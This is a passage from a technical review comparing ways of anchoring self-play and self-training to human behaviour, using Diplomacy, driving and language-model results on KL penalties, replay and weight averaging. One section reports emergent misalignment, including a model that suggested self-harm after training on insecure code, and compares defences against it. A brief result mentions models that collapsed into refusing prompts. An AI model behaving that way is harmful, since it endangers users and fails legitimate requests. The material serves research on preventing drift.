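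A one-on-one match in StarCraft II, a real-time strategy video game, is also zero-sum, yet DeepMind's AlphaStar relied on human data in three ways. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agent began with supervised training on human games and took as an extra input a summary of a strategy sampled from human data, such as the order in which to construct buildings. The agent also received a KL penalty for departing from the supervised policy, which was meant to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity", as quoted by Jacob and colleagues. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the agent ranked above 99.8% of active players.

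The minimax argument assumes that self-play can find good strategies. In StarCraft, RL from scratch has great difficulty discovering the variety of strategies that people use. Human data can therefore help even when the opponent's conventions are irrelevant, by guiding exploration toward strategies the agent might otherwise miss.

### Diplomacy, where the other players matter

Suppose two drivers choosing a side of the road each earn 1 if they pick the same side and 0 if they don't. Self-play can reach a perfect score on either side, but an agent that learned to drive on the left scores 0 with people who drive on the right.

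A KL penalty towards a clone that drives on the right 99% of the time rules out a convention of driving on the left only if the penalty is strong enough. Under the piKL formula with a penalty weight of λ = 1, the only stable outcome has nearly everyone driving on the right. At λ = 0.1, a population that drives on the left 99.5% of the time is also stable, because the benefit of matching the others multiplies the odds of driving on the left by about 20,000 (e^9.9), which outweighs the clone's 99 to 1 preference for the right. A weak penalty may therefore fail to pull agents out of a convention they have already settled on.

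The board game Diplomacy has this problem on a large scale. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres and write their orders simultaneously. Attacks often need support from another player's unit, which works only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must guess each other's intentions from their moves. In a draw, players share the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds, and seven equally good players average 14.3%.

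Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without human data. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it scored 87% against top human players over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for chance. They then applied the method to the seven-player game. The table gives the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another. SearchBot and DipNet are earlier agents that learned from human games.

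| Single agent | Against six DipNet | Against six SearchBot | Against six DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| Self-play from human-trained networks | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

DORA easily beat any outsider that joined six of its copies, but it scored below average when it was the outsider among SearchBots. When a second DORA was trained from a different random seed, each scored only 3% to 8% among six copies of the other. Self-play had evidently found several incompatible ways for seven players to cooperate.

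The agent in the last row started from networks trained on human games. During its training games, the researchers kept the network that proposed moves frozen at its human-trained version, and they stopped training early. Against SearchBots, the agent scored more than three times as much as DORA did. Human data therefore helped in seven-player Diplomacy, although the same learning method had beaten people without human data in the two-player game.

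#### A tournament with people

piKL improved on both clones and unpenalised search. Jacob and colleagues found that with λ = 0.1 the search predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much against six clones. With λ = 0.001, it beat unpenalised search by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy, so a mild anchor cost no strength there.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then built this penalty into self-play. Its agent, Diplodocus, draws a λ for each player from a range of values, because some people follow habit closely and others calculate. It usually chooses its own move with the smallest λ in the range, 0.0001, which hardly restrains its play when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The anchor works mainly through the other players, because Diplodocus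 expects them to act more or less like people.

The researchers tested two versions, with training ranges of 0.0001 to 0.1 (Low) and 0.01 to 0.1 (High). They also tested BRBot, which learned to maximise its score against pure clones. In each of 200 games, one agent played against six people, who knew that an AI was present but not which player it was. The ranking covers the 43 human and AI participants who played at least five games.

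| Agent | Score among various bots | Score among people | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error on 50 games per agent, so the tournament cannot show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each judged a Diplodocus version the strongest, and each named a Diplodocus version as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

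The 2022 paper retrained an agent without a penalty, and its moves diverged from human play as training went on, even though its networks began as human clones. It scored 15% among the various bots, barely above DORA. Diplodocus-High, whose reference stayed frozen throughout, improved its score while still predicting human moves well. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) also froze its reference when training an agent for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to stop the policy "drifting away from human conventions".

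### Driving

Driving mixes private goals with shared conventions, and nobody has an exact formula for good driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, rewarded simulated cars only for reaching their destinations. They cloned drivers from 200 recorded traffic scenes of nine seconds each, about 30 minutes in all, and trained agents by self-play with the loss

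(1 − λ) · L_PPO + λ · KL(ρ‖π)

where L_PPO is PPO's usual loss. They report their best trade-off at λ = 0.06.

The penalty is a forward KL, unlike the usual penalty for language models, and is computed in the situations the agent reaches in self-play. It therefore resembles replay, except that the clone provides human-like actions for situations that no human recording covers.

The table shows results on 10,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on. In self-play, one policy controls every car. In replay, it controls one car, and the others follow the recorded paths of human drivers.

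| Agent | Self-play: goal reached | Self-play: collisions | Replay: goal reached | Replay: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone only | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Self-play, no anchor | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Self-play, anchored | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

In self-play on the 200 training scenes, the anchored agent reached its goal 93.4% of the time and collided in 3.0% of cases, against 93.4% and 4.0% without an anchor. The two agents differed more when the other cars behaved like people. Although their reward curves were similar, the KL divergence from the clone stayed small with the anchor and kept growing without it.

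The anchored agent drove more like the recorded drivers than the unanchored agent did. Its average distance from their positions was 0.54, compared with 1.32 for the unanchored agent and 0.31 for the clone. Its average speed error was 1.82, compared with 5.07 and 0.84. These figures also come from the training scenes. The anchor was imperfect because the researchers had to infer the drivers' steering and acceleration from noisy positions. Even replaying these inferred actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time. RL corrected many of these errors, but the off-road rate rose as λ increased.

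#### How much human driving is enough

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used a faster simulator to study how the amount of human data affects the result. They trained agents from scratch on 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. SMART, in the last row, is an imitation model trained on human recordings without self-play. All figures are for replay on 10,000 held-out scenes.

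| Human data for the anchor | Collisions the agent caused | Off-road | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART, 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Anchoring the agent to thirty minutes of human driving cut its at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data added little. The share of fully successful trips hardly changed, however, because the anchored agents left the road more often. With only ten minutes of data, anchoring lowered that share.

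The anchor also made collisions less severe. Of the collisions that the unanchored agent caused, 23.3% changed a car's speed by more than 15 mph, against 2.0% for the anchored agent. The anchored agents yielded more and took longer per trip, 64 time steps instead of 38. An overall realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not rise further with more. SMART scored 0.755 but drove less safely, so a higher realism score did not mean safer driving.

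These tests are weaker than the Diplomacy tournament in that the recorded drivers do not brake or swerve when the agent does something odd. Cornelisse and colleagues also tried 200 especially difficult scenes, in which the anchored agents caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. They leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads.

Better rewards can replace part of the anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues describe GIGAFLOW (2025) as a self-play system that produced natural, cautious driving without human data, though its developers had to tune nine reward terms and randomise the training conditions. *SPACeR* (2025) instead anchored self-play to a large imitation model trained on 500,000 recorded scenes, but running that model took so much compute that training was limited to 1 billion steps.

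### When success depends on human conventions

The results depend mainly on whether success requires matching what people do. In Go, an agent can abandon human habits because following them doesn't help an opponent against perfect play. In Diplomacy and driving, an agent that abandons them misreads its partners. The two versions of DORA are the clearest evidence, because they applied the same learning method to different games. AlphaStar shows that human data can also make a hard search easier.

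Some language tasks resemble Go and others Diplomacy. A maths problem with a known answer is like Go because its score does not depend on how a person would have solved it. This fits the recent practice of dropping the KL penalty for such tasks. However, a checker is less exact than the rules of Go, and human conventions matter again if people need to read the reasoning. Conversation and negotiation are closer to Diplomacy. The negotiating agents trained by Lewis and colleagues won more points against a frozen copy of themselves but slightly fewer against people. The Diplodocus paper calls language itself the clearest case, since agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

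Language models start from human text, so they are more like the unpenalised agent that began as a human clone than like DORA. That agent drifted, but all the players around it were changing in the same way. A fixed answer checker does not adapt to the model, which removes this source of drift. A loop in which one model both writes and grades is more vulnerable to it. If the writer and the grader change together, they could settle on standards that people do not share, much as DORA's copies settled on private ways of cooperating. None of these papers tested that possibility.

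The 30-minute figure is unlikely to transfer to language models. The driving network had about 650,000 parameters and a small set of possible actions, whereas a language model has to preserve conventions across thousands of subjects. The evaluation method transfers more easily. Unanchored agents looked excellent when tested with copies of themselves, and the problem became visible only when they were paired with people or with stand-ins built from human data.

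## Penalty and replay compared: drift, capability and compute

Most experiments so far tested one anchor against none, each with its own models, rewards and benchmarks, so their results cannot be used to rank the anchors. A few studies tested several anchors in one experiment, but they used a learned reward model, narrow sets of harmful examples or an automatic checker, and none had a model grade itself. None of these studies compared a KL penalty with replayed human text over several rounds of self-training. No known 2026 study does so, though one may exist.

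### Anchors in a loop with a learned reward

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, ran a self-training loop scored by a reward model that had learned from human preferences. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose pretraining text is public, so that they could replay some of that text. After fine-tuning it on conversations, they ran ten rounds of the following:

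1. The current model writes 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts.
2. The reward model picks the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the 2,048 selected answers, and the next round starts from the result.

As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

To test the anchors, Lin and colleagues ran the loop until the reward levelled off and collected the selected answers from all the rounds. They then went back to the starting model and fine-tuned it on this collection with an anchor in place. The anchors therefore acted in one training run on the loop's products, not in every round. The researchers tried:

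- stopping the loop early, after 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds
- a penalty on changes in the weights
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which confines the change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions
- a penalty on the squared difference between the outputs of the trained and starting models
- averaging the weights of the starting and trained models
- replaying pretraining text

They tested a KL penalty separately, with PPO.

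All the methods that needed no pretraining text reduced the loss of ability, but they also lowered the reward. For a given reward, averaging usually preserved more of the model's old abilities than nearly all the other methods did. Lin and colleagues show these results as curves, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

#### Replay and the KL penalty against averaging

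The replay runs mixed in between a quarter of a token and four tokens of pretraining text for every token of selected answers. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but lost to it on common sense and translation. The researchers suspect that the replayed sample was too small to cover every ability. The selected answers came to 400 million tokens, so the largest sample was 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining collection. (The paper gives 0.03%, which is the share that 400 million tokens would make up.)

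With PPO, Lin and colleagues tried KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger coefficient prevented some of the forgetting, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. The penalty still helped keep training stable. Between 0.05 and 0.3, a smaller coefficient led to a higher final reward, as theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward and began refusing prompts or leaving sentences unfinished. They saw this pattern across more than 20 runs.

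These results do not show whether replay or the KL penalty works better, because Lin and colleagues compared each with averaging under a different training algorithm. In the main comparison, they also judged methods by the same reward that training maximised, so a method could score well by preserving answers that the reward model overrated.

### How averaging works, and whether it lasts

To average two models, a developer combines each pair of corresponding weights:

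averaged weights = (1 − α) · starting weights + α · trained weights

α is set after training, so trying another value requires only a new evaluation, whereas each new setting of a KL penalty or replay weight requires a full training run.

Lin and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging with a simplified model in which each network relies on many weak features, any of which can fail. Two networks trained differently rely on partly different features, and their average can use both sets. This helps most where the old and new tasks need similar features, which is more likely in a network's early layers. Averaging only the first 8 of the 26 layers did improve both the reward and the benchmark scores.

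Giving the early, middle and late layers separate averaging ratios raised the win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, as judged by GPT-4. Its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The gains are small, but the usual trade-off would have lowered at least one of the scores.

The paper recommends α = 0.2 and reports that this reduces forgetting without hurting the reward. By the formula, the starting model would then supply 80% of the averaged weights. That seems high given that the reward doesn't drop, so 0.2 may instead be the starting model's share.

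Later papers report conflicting results on averaging. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) merges during training by having the optimiser combine each gradient with the weight changes from supervised fine-tuning. It reports higher rewards and less forgetting than averaging after training. Merging did not reduce forgetting in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*.

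In a self-training loop, a developer could average the model's weights with the original weights after every round, giving the newly trained weights a share α. If each round moved the weights by the same amount Δ, their distance from the original would settle at Δ · α/(1 − α), which is Δ at α = 0.5 and 4Δ at α = 0.8. Lin and colleagues did not test repeated averaging, and limiting how far the weights move does not guarantee a limit on how much the text changes.

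### A KL penalty against interleaved examples

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In one case, a model trained on insecure code suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of preventing this. It covers supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, not self-training, but the problem is similar because in both cases training on one subject changes behaviour on others.

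They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, using 5,400 examples at a time. A language-model judge then rated the models' answers to 24 open-ended question prompts on general subjects. The researchers tested these defences:

- **KL penalty.** The loss includes 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the training examples.
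- **Feature penalty.** The loss penalises changes in the network's internal signals.
- **Evil direction.** During training, the software adds a signal associated with malicious behaviour to the network, so that the weights have less need to change in that direction. It removes the signal afterwards.
- **Evil prompt.** During training, the instructions tell the model that it is a malicious assistant.
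- **Ordinary examples.** The program mixes harmless requests and good answers into the training data, adding 5% to its size. In one version they are random. In another, the program selects examples that deliberately misaligned models predict much worse than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

Each figure in the table is a percentage of answers, averaged over the four subjects. The last column shows how often the model gave harmful answers on the subject it was trained on, which measures how much it could still learn.

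| Defence | Broad misbehaviour, 7B | Broad misbehaviour, 32B | Incoherent answers, 7B | Harmful answers on the trained subject, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 30.3 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Feature penalty | 18.8 | – | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Evil direction | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Evil prompt | 11.5 | 4.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random ordinary examples | 2.2 | 5.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
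| Selected ordinary examples | 1.0 | 4.5 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty and the ordinary examples both prevented most of the broad misbehaviour. The penalty also roughly halved how much the model learned from its training data, while the examples left this amount unchanged. Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected examples work best overall, but on the larger model the KL penalty prevented more misbehaviour than 5% of selected examples did. Each score comes from a single run.

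#### Which harmless tasks suffered

The researchers then trained models on three tasks that do not cause misalignment. The first was simplifying algebraic expressions, with the operators' meanings either unchanged or swapped (a plus sign might mean multiplication, for example). The second was answering questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers and rarely appears in training data. In the third, a 3-billion-parameter model learned school maths by GRPO, with a language model scoring its answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

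| Training | Usual operators | Swapped operators, three versions | Faroese | School maths, by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 66.3 |
| No defence | 37.0 | 30 to 38 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0 to 1 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Evil direction | 36.8 | 32 to 39 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Random ordinary examples | 35.9 | 29 to 38 | 40.9 | 91.3 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped operators. The original model strongly predicts the usual meaning of a plus sign, and the penalty pulls the new model toward those predictions on the same examples that are meant to change them. Replayed ordinary examples involve other requests, so they do not directly oppose the new task. But the penalty slightly raised the score in Faroese, so unfamiliar material alone does not explain the failure.

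In the maths experiment, accuracy fell as the penalty grew stronger, from 87.7% at a coefficient of 0.1 to 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1.0, which is below the untrained model. Replacing the penalty with alternating batches of ordinary examples kept accuracy between 89% and 94%, even when the replayed share reached 50%. The test had only 100 problems, so the gap between training with the weakest penalty and training with neither method may be noise.

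These results support replay as a method, but they are weak evidence about human text because the ordinary examples came from WildGuardMix, a dataset of mainly synthetic answers. Kaczér and colleagues also replayed answers that the reference model, the original model before further training, had written to the same prompts. On the 32-billion-parameter model, this prevented about as much misbehaviour as replaying random dataset answers (5.1% against 5.2%) and produced fewer incoherent answers (1.8% against 7.4%). A developer without human examples can therefore replay the reference model's answers instead, although a self-training loop that relies on them would inherit that model's errors.

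A KL penalty may protect a model only during training that uses it. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that broad misalignment appeared after a little further training without the penalty.

### What a penalty adds to training on the model's own answers

RL limits how far a model drifts to some extent even without an anchor. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this effect in *RL's Razor*. Starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they trained dozens of models by supervised fine-tuning and dozens more by GRPO, on maths, science questions and the use of software tools. The supervised models learned from answers by DeepSeek-R1 for maths and GPT-4o for science. The GRPO models had a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They then compared the models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task.

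As the RL models improved at the new task, their old abilities hardly changed, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost ability, most sharply in maths. Shenfeld and colleagues also fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to models that had reached similar accuracy and compared their internal representations with those of the starting model. On a scale where 1 means no change, RL scored 0.94 and supervised fine-tuning 0.56. Since Wikipedia is mostly human-written, this is fairly direct evidence about drift from human writing.

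#### A correction to the forgetting law

In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert quotes an R² of 0.96 for the link between KL and forgetting. That figure comes from a toy experiment in which Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. In their language models, R² was 0.71. They attribute the lower value to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

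The toy experiment allowed them to compare other measures of change. The table shows how well each predicted forgetting.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in the weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The weak results for weight changes may help explain why weight penalties did worse than averaging in Lin and colleagues' experiment. A weight penalty is the same for all changes of a given size, including those that cause no forgetting.

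Supervised fine-tuning can cause as little forgetting as RL if its examples are close enough to the original model's outputs. In the toy task, any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully correct labels closest to the original network's predictions, and a network trained on them forgot less than one trained by RL. This suggests that replaying a human answer that resembles what the model would have written changes the model less than replaying an equally good answer in another style.

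#### A plain self-training loop forgets little

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, RL trains on the model's own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model only on its own correct answers, which is the simplest kind of self-training loop with an automatic checker. It forgot about as little as GRPO did. A model trained on pairs of right and wrong answers written by others forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* likewise found that KL regularisation was not the main reason why RL forgets less.

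Neither result shows that a penalty is useless. Shenfeld and colleagues ran GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1 on the toy task but did not report its result separately. Their theory explains why a penalty should add little when answers either pass or fail. They prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward reaches the fully correct model closest to the starting model in reverse KL, which RL with a very weak KL penalty would also reach. A real network does not meet these conditions exactly.

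Lin and colleagues also trained a model on its own selected answers, yet it forgot a great deal. The scorer may explain much of the difference. Once every answer passes a checker, further selection changes nothing. A reward model with graded scores always ranks some answers above others, so each round pushes the model further. If each round reproduced the selected answers perfectly, choosing the best of 32 answers and then the best of 32 from the resulting model would be the same as choosing the best of 1,024 from the original. The table shows the KL from the starting model under that assumption.

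| Rounds | Best of 32 by graded score | Pass or fail, for a problem first solved 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 nats | 1.6 nats |
| 2 | 5.9 nats | 1.6 nats |
| 5 | 16.3 nats | 1.6 nats |
| 10 | 33.7 nats | 1.6 nats |

Real training moves the model less than this, and the two studies used different models and data. But the calculation suggests that an explicit penalty is worth using with graded scores, where a frozen reference limits drift that would otherwise keep growing. With a reliable checker, the penalty mostly counteracts random drift among correct answers and can hold back learning.

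### The anchors side by side

Kaczér and colleagues call the training overhead of a KL penalty negligible. With LoRA, the developer can get the reference model by switching off the trained changes and doesn't need a second copy of the model.

The table summarizes the main evidence on each anchor. The figures come from different models and tasks, so they show whether an anchor worked in its own setting but cannot be compared across rows.

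| Anchor | What it holds fixed | Texts on which it acts | Extra compute and storage | Best evidence that it limits drift | Measured capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, frozen reference | Probabilities of answers, relative to the reference | The model's answers to the training prompts | One reference pass per answer; usually a second copy of the model | Ackermann and colleagues: 55.5% maths accuracy under a language-model judge, against 1.9% without a penalty | Liu and colleagues: maths score of 29.6 at β = 0.5, against 41.4 without a penalty |
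| KL penalty with resets | Distance from the latest reference only | The same | The same | None for total drift; Ackermann and colleagues: summaries 8 to 16 points better on three of four models | Ackermann and colleagues: up to 3.6 points below a fixed penalty on general instructions |
| Pretraining text in RL | Probability of ordinary documents | Random pretraining documents | About double the training time for InstructGPT; access to the corpus | Ouyang and colleagues: SQuADv2 score of 69.9, against 52.0 without the text and 69.8 for GPT-3 | Slightly lower reward; less truthful answers than PPO alone |
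| Replayed demonstrations | Probability of stored answers | Stored answers to similar prompts | Extra gradient work for each example; a small dataset | Lowe and colleagues: alternating human examples with self-play beat switching once | Yan and colleagues: maths score of 40.1, against 45.5 for RL alone, with answers by DeepSeek-R1 |
| Interleaved ordinary examples | Good behaviour outside the training subject | General requests | 5% more data; a scoring pass if selected | Kaczér and colleagues: broad misbehaviour of 1.0% to 2.2%, against 18.8% | No clear loss on three harmless tasks |
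| Averaged weights | A position between the starting and trained weights | None directly; it changes the weights | A copy of the starting weights; one evaluation per ratio | Lin and colleagues: a better trade-off than nearly all other methods, though a later test found no benefit | Lower reward at some averaging ratios |
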